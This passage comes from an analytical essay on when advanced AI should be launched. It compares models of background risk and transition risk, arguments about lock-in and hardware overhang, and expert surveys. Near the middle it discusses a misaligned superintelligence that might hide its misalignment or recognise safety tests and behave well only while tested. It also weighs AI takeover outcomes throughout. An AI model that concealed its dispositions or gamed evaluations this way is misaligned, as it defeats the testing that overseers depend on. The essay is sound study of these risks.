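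It is possible to check how close the two civilisations would have to be for Barnett's objection to cancel Bostrom's argument. If a takeover leaves a civilisation worth a fraction q of ours, preventing it saves only 1 − q of the future. On Greenblatt's figure, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of takeover by more than one in 10 billion divided by (1 − q):

| Expected worth of an AI civilisation, compared with ours | Cut in takeover risk that justifies a year's delay |
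|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half | 1 in 5 billion |
| 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| The same | No cut is enough |
| More | Preventing a takeover is itself a loss |

Even at 99 per cent, the required reduction is tiny. So the objection matters little to someone who expects an AI civilisation to be even slightly worse, but it reverses the conclusion for someone who expects it to be better. Greenblatt similarly said that whether humans keep control clearly has an enormous effect, though people can argue about whether the effect is good.

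Barnett's other reply is that the effect might not last. If alignment only changes the values of the next generation of AI systems, later changes could undo the effect, and the short-term benefits of faster progress would then count for more. This is again a disagreement about lock-in, because anyone persuaded by MacAskill's mechanisms has a reason to expect the effect to last. Barnett thinks some forms of lock-in are likely but is sceptical about the more extreme ones.

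### Whose values would be locked in?

If advanced AI lets powerful people make their values permanent, its arrival date helps determine who those people are. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagined Stalin acquiring the necessary technology in the 1950s. In 1952 Stalin could have used it to rule forever, but he died in March 1953, and by 1954 other men would have controlled it. One of them, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him in 1956. The Soviet Union's rivals could also have preserved their own faults, since several American states still enforced racial segregation and Britain and France governed large colonies. If the world's laws had been made permanent in 1780, slavery would have remained legal.

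These examples suggest that a later arrival would be better, and over centuries that may well be true. But the trend is much less reliable over the ten or twenty years by which anyone could realistically move the date of advanced AI. Germany was a democracy in 1928 and a Nazi dictatorship in 1938. More recently, as MacAskill notes, political leaders have entrenched their power in Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus.

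Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between a short delay and a long one. Suppose the values of powerful people improve by one point a decade on average, but chance events typically push them up or down by five points in the same time. If each decade's events are independent, a ten-year delay has a 58 per cent chance of leaving better values in charge. A delay of 100 years has a 74 per cent chance, and one of 500 years a 92 per cent chance. A ten-year delay still brings an average improvement of one point, which could be valuable if the result lasts for millions of years. But this depends on the upward trend being real and continuing.

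There is also reason to doubt the trend. People who judge the past by their own values will usually see improvement, because change has brought the world closer to what they believe now. They would see this even if values had changed at random. The end of slavery is better evidence of improvement than most changes, because the people it freed had always wanted it.

In an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make unnoticed errors permanent. Locking in the best guesses of 2050 would carry the same risk. He recommends keeping options open and doesn't propose a better date for advanced AI to arrive. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists slowing the intelligence explosion as one way to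 keep options open, which concerns the speed of the transition more than its date.

Barnett suspects that a 100-year delay devoted to alignment research would slightly raise the chance of lock-in. He leans against such a delay partly because he fears that the resulting order would restrict innovation and slowly decay. The increased chance of lock-in is plausible, since a constitution enforced by AGI would work only if the AGI were aligned. The argument from values therefore supports delay only if politics or moral understanding improves in the meantime, and neither is guaranteed to.

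### Does safety research need more time?

The best-known argument that a later date would be safer comes from Yudkowsky (2013). *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* suggested that slower economic growth might be good news because it would leave more time to work out how to build Friendly AI (FAI). Yudkowsky thought this would take a long series of mathematical insights, each building on earlier ones, whereas people working at the same time could cobble together unfriendly AI from many pieces. He also thought unfriendly AI would benefit more from raw computing power. He would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

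Suppose that building powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research, which any number of people can share. Making it safe takes 30 steps, which must be done in order and each take a year no matter how many researchers are hired. With 25 people working on powerful AI, it arrives after 40 years, ten years after the safety work is complete. With 50, it arrives after 20 years, when a third of the safety work remains.

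In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, a cryptographer, gave an example in which unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and currently gets 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 units and gets one a year. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises the amount of work on both by 5 per cent a year, unfriendly AI arrives in about 36 years.

But in both cases, people have done 100 units of safety work when unfriendly AI arrives, because the two kinds of work grow together. In this example, growth does harm only by leaving fewer years for something else to change the balance. Yudkowsky thought the balance was already changing, because the movement of people interested in the problem was growing faster than the economy. Another reader pointed out that the movement might also grow faster in a richer world, and nobody knew by how much.

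Katja Grace, who later led the survey of technological jumps, thought economic growth would have the opposite effect to the one Yudkowsky described. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do, in order, work that would otherwise have needed several people, each of whom would have had to start by learning what the others knew. Self-driving cars and better coffee lids save time for everybody, including people who work on safety, so in her view growth is more like having extra time than having less.

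Grace's reply works to the extent that growth gives researchers more time or better tools. It doesn't work if the delay comes from how long a person needs to understand a hard problem, since better consumer products do little to shorten that. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up most activities but not thinking and preparing, though she didn't find this obvious.

Christiano objected in the same discussion that the argument needs too many things to be true:

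1. The most important influence on the future is whether AI is friendly.
2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
3. The result depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep stable goals.
4. The main obstacle to that theory is that the work has to be done in sequence.
5. A 1 per cent boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how much of the work happens in parallel.

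He gave each of these no more than an even chance of being true, and all five together less than 1 per cent. Even if they were all true, he thought other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, would be much larger. Growth also speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but it speeds up accidents and conflicts less, and ageing hardly at all.

Yudkowsky answered that almost anything, including the moon landings, looks improbable when split into enough steps. He thought the second claim was irrelevant and the third and fourth amounted to one claim. He gave odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the third and fourth together, and at least 10 to 1 for the fifth. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a roughly 50 to 65 per cent chance that all of these claims are true. He also argued that he needed only a better reason to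 expect harm than anyone had to expect benefit, and he didn't think the arguments about war and cooperation were good enough.

Christiano's criticism seems right about economic growth, which affects so many things that its effect on the order of AI research is hard to isolate. Yudkowsky agreed that basic research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other influence could dominate it. The criticism is much weaker against a delay that applies only to AI. If developers stopped training more capable systems while safety research continued, safety researchers would gain time directly and the fifth claim would be unnecessary.

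The fourth claim has become more doubtful since 2013, because much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers can run many of these experiments at once, but only after the models exist. Yudkowsky was right that capability research would benefit enormously from computing power. But if safety research also needs capable models to study, delaying those models gives researchers less useful time than the length of the delay suggests.

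### Better chips and a faster jump

Computing power is also the basis of an argument for an earlier date. A hardware overhang exists when people have much more computing power than current AI software can use well. If someone then develops software that can use this power, they can immediately run it very fast or in many copies. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but never built it. If he had built it, people might have started programming, and then worrying about AI, long before computers were powerful enough for an overhang to be dangerous.

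Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving while people search for it, so the later the software arrives, the more abrupt its effects. If the cost of a computation kept falling at the 53 per cent a year that Nordhaus measured, the same computation would cost about 1/1,900 as much after ten years. A company that could have afforded ten copies of a human-level AI at the start could then afford 19,000.

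Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concluded from similar reasoning in 2023 that the safest combination seemed to be an early arrival followed by slow progress. He thought an early start would leave less of an overhang, and slow progress would give people time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe.

The success of AI has paid for a huge expansion in chips and data centres, contrary to the argument's assumption that chips improve at the same rate whether or not AI does. OpenAI contributed to this expansion by announcing Stargate, a data centre programme, with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. An early start can therefore bring the hardware forward too, which removes part of the advantage Altman hoped for. Leading developers also already use vast amounts of computing power to train their models, whereas the simplest version of the argument assumes that machines sit idle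 until software can use them.

Capable AI arrived early, but progress since then has not been slow. METR's findings at Anthropic point to an acceleration. This isn't a fair test of OpenAI's reasoning, however, because nobody knows how fast progress would have been if systems like today's had first appeared in 2035, on that year's chips.

The concern is still relevant to the design of a pause. If governments stopped companies from training more capable models but let them keep buying chips, the companies could use all of those chips at once when the pause ended. Limiting chip purchases too would reduce the resulting jump in capability. Some surplus of computing power is likely at any date, because the computers needed to train a model can run a very large number of copies of it afterwards.

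### How the considerations compare

These arguments can't be added up, because several of them are about different quantities. The direct loss from a few years' delay is so small on an impersonal view that any effect on the chance of a good transition will probably outweigh it, but on a person-affecting view the loss is large enough to be comparable to that effect.

| Consideration | Direction | What it assumes |
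|---|---|---|
| All progress moves together | The date hardly matters | Dangers and remedies speed up equally, and progress eventually reaches a limit |
| Natural disasters | Slightly earlier | A more advanced civilisation would survive them more often |
| Humanity's end date is fixed | Earlier | The final years will be better than the present |
| Humanity's end comes sooner if progress does | Later | Present life is worth having, and going faster avoids no risk |
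| Background risk | Earlier | Advanced AI would reduce the danger |
| Unused stars | Very slightly earlier | Future people count, and the delay doesn't change the risk |
| Deaths before better medicine arrives | Earlier, unless the risk from AI is high | Advanced AI would greatly extend lives |
| AI could build a civilisation of its own | Weakens the case for delay | That civilisation would be about as good as ours, or better |
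| Values at the moment of lock-in | Later over centuries, unclear over decades | Values keep improving, and AI would make them permanent |
| Safety research has to be done in sequence | Later | Safety work can continue without more capable models |
| Hardware overhang | Earlier | Software is the bottleneck, and chips improve regardless of AI |

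## Models of the best time to introduce advanced AI

Background risk and transition risk are easier to compare than most of these considerations, because both are chances that civilisation won't survive. Waiting lets background risk accumulate, but it also gives people time to reduce transition risk. The combined risk should be smallest somewhere between launching advanced AI at once and never launching it.

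### The simplest model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimal model of this trade-off by Binder (2021). Superintelligence either goes well, after which humanity is safe for good, or goes badly, and humanity dies out. Let h be the background risk per year, and let p be the transition risk of launching now. Safety work lowers p at a rate of g a year. If p starts at p₀ and people wait t years, the chance of surviving both dangers is

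e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt))

One more year of waiting costs h × (1 − p), because a disaster during that year only makes a difference if the launch would have gone well. The same year of safety work gains g × p. Waiting is worthwhile until the cost and the gain are equal:

h × (1 − p) = g × p, so p = h / (g + h)

Suppose background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, safety work lowers transition risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and transition risk is 20 per cent today. The best time to launch is when transition risk has fallen to 0.001/0.051, or about 2 per cent, which takes about 46 years.

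| Years of waiting | Transition risk at launch | Chance of a disaster before launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 2% | 90.8% |
| 46 | 2% | 4.5% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.4% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 18% | 82% |

Launching advanced AI at any time between 30 and 60 years from now gives a chance of survival within one percentage point of the maximum. Missing the best date by a decade therefore matters little, but launching today would be worse than waiting 200 years.

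In the model, the best wait is longest when safety work makes moderately slow progress. If transition risk falls by 20 per cent a year, the best wait is about 18 years, because the work is soon done. At 1 per cent a year, it is about 79 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best, because the background danger grows as fast as safety work can offset it. If safety work achieved nothing, launching at once would be best even at a risk of 99 per cent, since a civilisation that faces a constant danger for ever is certain to die eventually.

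That last result depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can end background risk. If treaties, vaccines or settlements on other planets could end it too, such a gamble would be unnecessary.

The model also treats every surviving civilisation as equally good, which leaves out most of the argument about lock-in. A simple change allows for it. If each year of waiting is expected to make the surviving civilisation better by a fraction k, the best moment is the one for a background risk of h − k. An improvement of only 0.1 per cent a year would cancel the background risk in the example, and there would be no reason to stop waiting while it continued. If values were instead getting worse by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait would fall from 46 years to 33. Nobody can measure such small trends in the values of the people who will control advanced AI, so the date that is best for survival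 may not be best for the value of the future. (The loss from stars burning unused is far too small to affect the result.)

### How large is the background risk?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) took estimates of background risk from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural dangers combined. McAleese's total is roughly 0.003 per cent a year, a thirtieth of the figure in the example above. At McAleese's rate, the best wait would be about 116 years.

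McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a number between Ord's 10 per cent for this century, which assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to prevent catastrophe, and the 90 per cent or more that McAleese thought possible without any alignment work. He also guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On these guesses, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

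McAleese acknowledges that these guesses are very uncertain, but argues that they only need to be roughly right when the two sides differ by a factor of 300. This is fair if he is counting the right background dangers. But Ord thinks most of the danger from sources other than AI comes from technology people haven't yet built. He estimates the risk over the century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin, and 1 in 50 for other dangers of human origin. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 8 per cent.

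An 8 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.09 per cent a year, close to the 0.1 per cent in the example. In practice the risk would not be spread evenly. A new kind of biotechnology could make one decade very dangerous, and an aligned superintelligence would be much more useful if it arrived just before that decade than just after it.

McAleese concludes that dangers from other technologies could make it better to introduce advanced AI sooner if they are larger than the danger from AI or are growing. On his figures, though, delay is much safer. Launching in 2022 would have given humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival, whereas waiting 50 years would have given it about 96 per cent, with the other dangers spread evenly over time. An earlier launch would be better only if other technologies were much more dangerous, or progress in alignment much slower, than he assumes.

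The progress could well be slower. McAleese assumes that risk falls in a straight line, while the simple model assumes that each year removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, both assumptions imply a fall of about one percentage point in the next year, but after 20 years the risk is zero on the straight line and still 7.4 per cent on the curve. McAleese lists reasons for each pattern. Progress may slow because researchers solve the easiest problems first, but more researchers are joining the field, and their experiments become more relevant as today's systems come to resemble the ones that will matter.

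Transition risk could even rise during a delay. McAleese worries that cheaper computer hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford a safety team and are hard for regulators to find. More competitors would also make it harder for any of them to slow down. The rate g therefore reflects everything that changes during the delay, not just alignment research.

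### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom asks how long people now alive can expect to live, rather than whether civilisation survives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die.

His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

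(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it only raised the average from 40 remaining years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

But people can also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom lets m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). As in the simplest model, safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe at a constant rate g. Life expectancy then has two parts, the years people can expect before the launch and the years they can expect after it:

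(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt)) / m₁

This is highest when

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

If safety progress lowers the risk, p, by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when p is about 32 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it is already below that level, so launching at once would be best for people now alive. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait would be about 9 years, compared with 65 years in the simplest model.

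### Why 46 years becomes none

The two formulas are nearly the same. Bostrom's has the small extra term m₁ because people still die after a successful launch. Without that term, his formula is the same h / (g + h), with an individual's yearly risk of death in place of civilisation's.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch when transition risk falls to | Wait if it is 20% now |
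|---|---|---|---|
| Human civilisation | 0.1% | 2% | 46 years |
| A government with a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed | 1% | 17% | 4 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 25% | None |
| The average person alive today | 2.5% | 33% | None |
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 67% | None |

Every row uses the same rate of safety progress and the same transition risk. The wait falls to zero because, in the example, a person is about 25 times as likely to die in a given year as civilisation is. Bostrom's extra term only lowers the average person's threshold from 33 to 32 per cent.

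In Bostrom's calculation, waiting 46 years to launch advanced AI raises civilisation's chance of survival from 80 per cent to nearly 94, but cuts the expected remaining lifetime of people now alive from 1,120 years to about 460, mainly because two thirds of them would die before the launch. Children born in the meantime would also benefit from a safer launch, but the calculation leaves them out, even though they would be most of the world's population by then.

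The second row implies that a government in danger may rationally take a much larger gamble than would be good for humanity. It also implies that sharing safety techniques may help less than one would expect. Suppose the transition risk is initially 30 per cent. The endangered government would wait about 12 years, until the risk had fallen to 17 per cent. With a technique that immediately halved the risk, it would launch at once, at 15 per cent. The technique would therefore bring the launch forward by about 12 years but reduce the risk at launch by only 2 percentage points.

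When Bostrom refines his formula so that people care 3 per cent less about each year than the one before, a 1,400-year life counts for less, and the threshold falls from 32 to 23 per cent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 37 per cent. Even if it were infinitely better, the threshold would only reach 52 per cent, because people who want to reach that future have a reason to make the launch safer first.

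He also allows for most people valuing their thousandth extra year less than their first. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This adjustment makes longer waits better, but he finds that it doesn't greatly change the results.

Medical progress that doesn't need superintelligence would be the strongest influence in the other direction. If ordinary research raised the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the basic threshold would fall to 18 per cent. If it gave people the full 1,400 years, the threshold would fall to zero, and the only reason to take any risk would be the hope of a better life. Several readers complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits attractive,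 but noted that progress has been slow.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until somebody has built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can only study weaker systems before then. He then expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, while researchers test the actual system and use it to help with the work. Progress would still be fast for about another year, slower for several years, and very slow from then on.

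The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a system that is ready to launch has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Safety work then lowers the risk by 70 per cent a year for four months, by 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months, and by 5 per cent a year after that. Bostrom's basic formula gives a separate threshold for each stage:

| Time since the system was ready | Yearly fall in risk | Waiting helps people now alive if the risk is above | Risk at the end of the stage |
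|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 months | 70% | 2% | 13% |
| Next 12 months | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Later | 5% | 32% | |

The best choice for people alive today is to pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of 10 per cent. If progress were instead a steady 5 per cent a year, their best choice would be to launch immediately at a risk of 20 per cent. Bostrom's own results are similar, and in most of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

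He also finds that it is often best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would, so that rapid progress begins while more of them are alive to benefit. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Someone who cares about the survival of civilisation would also want a pause, but a much longer one. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is about 34 years after the system is ready, when the risk from launching has fallen to 2 per cent. The burst of safety progress shortens the best wait by only 12 years. So Bostrom's assumption about safety research explains why a pause is worthwhile, but the pause is short because his calculation counts only existing people.

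The assumption is plausible, since much alignment research already consists of experiments on existing models, but nobody has tested it on a system that could deploy itself. Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its abilities. If it did, studying the actual system could make researchers more confident without reducing the danger.

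In Bostrom's model of safety testing, researchers initially consider it equally likely that a system's risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, so their average estimate is 50 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. If it passes the first test, the researchers' estimate falls to about 20 per cent, and if it fails, their estimate rises to about 80 per cent. The best policy is therefore to use the test results to decide when to introduce the system. But a system that could recognise the test and behave well during it would pass whatever its true risk, and the researchers would still lower their estimate to about 20 per cent.

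A pause also needs someone able to carry it out. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, which would be too short for the 16-month pause in the example. A government ban or an international treaty could last longer, but it could also leave a hardware overhang, become permanent, push development into secret military projects, or require so much surveillance that it leads towards tyranny.

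He lists many more ways a pause could go wrong than benefits, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of them are. The list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it isn't evidence that most pauses would do more harm than good. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Would it be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A reader pointed out in an online discussion that the first calculation would then favour killing 97 per cent of people if that were the only way for superintelligence to let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider this exchange monstrous, but it would raise the total for every 100 people from 4,000 years of life to 4,200.

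The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the survivors in the exchange could have children and rebuild civilisation, while the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving no survivors. So anyone who rejects the exchange and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the first calculation was meant only to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what it leaves out. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The exchange would also leave some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes. The reader admitted overlooking that last point but didn't think it rescued the argument.

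Bostrom is right that two acts with the same expected number of life-years can differ morally. A surgeon may perform a very dangerous operation on a dying patient who wants it, but may not kill 97 patients to save three. But the reader's example shows that life expectancy alone can't settle the matter, and this is also true of the later models. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 5 per cent a year, the date that is best for existing people still leaves a 32 per cent chance that everyone dies.

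A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Haggstrom says might be too much to ask. He thinks it is reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population for what he considers the most momentous action in history. Leaving out consent is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that killed everyone.

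### What do people alive today want?

A calculation that counts only existing people can still take the future into account, because existing people may care about what happens after they die. Haggstrom says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's calculation leaves this preference out. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey on whether people would accept this trade.

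Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families may roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have longer to live without it, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake. His view seems reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but nothing obvious offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

In the online discussion, critics cited plans to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years as evidence that societies care about people who don't exist yet. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such projects than on present-day services, and often leave large debts to later generations. Both points can be true, since people may care much less about the future than about themselves and still be unwilling to risk humanity having no future.

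Even moderate concern for future generations would substantially change the best date to launch advanced AI. One reader adjusted Bostrom's model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk that the launch ends humanity starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best wait for existing people is about 9 years, which gives them an average of about 774 more years of life. If they accept a tenth less, they can wait about 22 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 32 per cent to 16 per cent.

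Other readers objected that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as a few people using AI systems they control to keep everyone else in servitude forever. In Bostrom's basic model, a failed launch leaves no further years of life and so has a value of zero. Including outcomes with negative value would lower the acceptable risk, especially for people who think permanent tyranny is a likely kind of failure.

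Haggstrom is also angry about Bostrom's choice of subject. Bostrom's earlier papers helped to found longtermism, yet this one leaves future generations to later work. Haggstrom calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers may remember only the conclusion.

In response to similar complaints, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that this moral view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He had planned to analyse the best timing for humanity's survival too, but left it out because the paper was already long, and said that it "might never get done". His defence is fair for the mathematics, but the recommendation to move quickly depends most on the assumption about whose survival counts, and changing that assumption can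 turn a 46-year wait into none.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a related choice, in which AI makes people richer instead of saving them from ageing. In Bostrom's summary, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, and a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing decides how long to run it. As people become richer, another dollar adds less to their wellbeing, but they have just as much life to lose, so at some point the extra growth may stop being worth the danger.

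Jones found that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. A simpler calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose people today value a year of life as much as six years' income, and AI would multiply everyone's income by ten but might kill everyone first. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

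| Value of each doubling of income | Largest acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes | If it also doubles remaining lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 28% | 64% |
| Half as much as the last | 13% | 57% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 8% | 54% |

When AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk differs more than threefold between the top and bottom rows. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk in every row and make the rows differ much less, because even people who have little use for more money would value a second lifetime. Jones likewise found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI would also reduce mortality. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on the hope of longer lives than on economic growth.

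In Jones's model, the yearly danger never falls, so pausing doesn't make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety progress from pausing or investing, and growth that doesn't come from AI. With these additions, a planner gives up less by introducing AI later, because waiting can make AI safer and the economy keeps growing in the meantime.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published a model in 2020 that is more favourable to speed, and later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. In Bostrom's summary of the 2020 version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it can build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Richer societies spend a larger share of their income on safety, for the same reason that Jones's planner eventually stops running AI. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve the chance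 of surviving it, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years, with a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year. Humanity would then have an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. If growth were twice as fast, the period might last only 50 years. Even if faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the chance of survival would rise to 86 per cent. If faster growth doubled the yearly risk to 0.4 per cent, it would not improve the chance of survival, because the risk would be twice as high for half as long.

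Introducing advanced AI earlier would help in this way only if most of the danger came from other sources, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, because the launch itself is a one-time risk that an earlier date can't reduce.

Aschenbrenner's model also gives reason to doubt the simplest model's assumption that background risk is constant. If ordinary economic growth would make civilisation safe within a century, people could wait until then and take as long as they liked over alignment. But if background risk is about to rise, because AI systems that are not yet superintelligent help people to make biological weapons, waiting becomes more dangerous. Raising the background risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year cuts the best wait in the original example from 46 years to about 4.

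## What experts, laboratories and governments say about the pace

The best launch date in these models depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as today's transition risk and the speed of safety progress, so people who have to decide anyway often ask experts. Expert judgement can be well informed, but it varies with who is asked, what interests they have and how the question is worded.

### Surveys of AI researchers

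AI Impacts, the group that looked for sudden jumps in technology, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

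Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a combined estimate of 2042 for when machines would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate had been 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together. AI Impacts isn't sure why they are 56 years apart.

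Neither date is very reliable on its own. The trend is more informative because the questions barely changed across the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The move towards earlier dates therefore probably reflects a real change in respondents' views.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts also asked them about an intelligence explosion, specifically whether, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could then become more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents split almost evenly between those who thought this at least as likely as not and those who thought it unlikely. They also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. The best models at the time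 could complete only tasks that take people a few minutes, so these answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that opinion was still divided in more recent interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Although they all received the same definition of AGI, 22 per cent thought it already existed and 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Twenty-six per cent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35 per cent expected this to take between 3 and 25 years.

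Nearly 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, that figure could easily be off by nine percentage points, because the sample was only 103. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey, possibly the same one, wanted to slow or stop that development.

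The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 was 5 per cent. A survey of thousands of researchers is much less selective than an audience, but 90 per cent of those invited did not reply, so the bias could still be substantial. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less.

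Whether slower would be better is also partly a moral question. In the latest AI Impacts round, the median estimate of the same risk rose to 10 per cent. If that were the risk of launching today, the simplest model would favour waiting about 33 years, while Bostrom's calculation for people now alive would favour launching at once. AI researchers may know more than most people about the size of the risk, but they aren't trained to judge whose interests should count.

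### Forecasts checked against progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts for specific, testable predictions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the panel in 2025 gave AI about an 81 per cent chance or more of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. By December 2026 there were AI-written solutions to two of these problems. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions one for the Riemann hypothesis, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions one for the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept either proof, the lower forecasts will look much too low.

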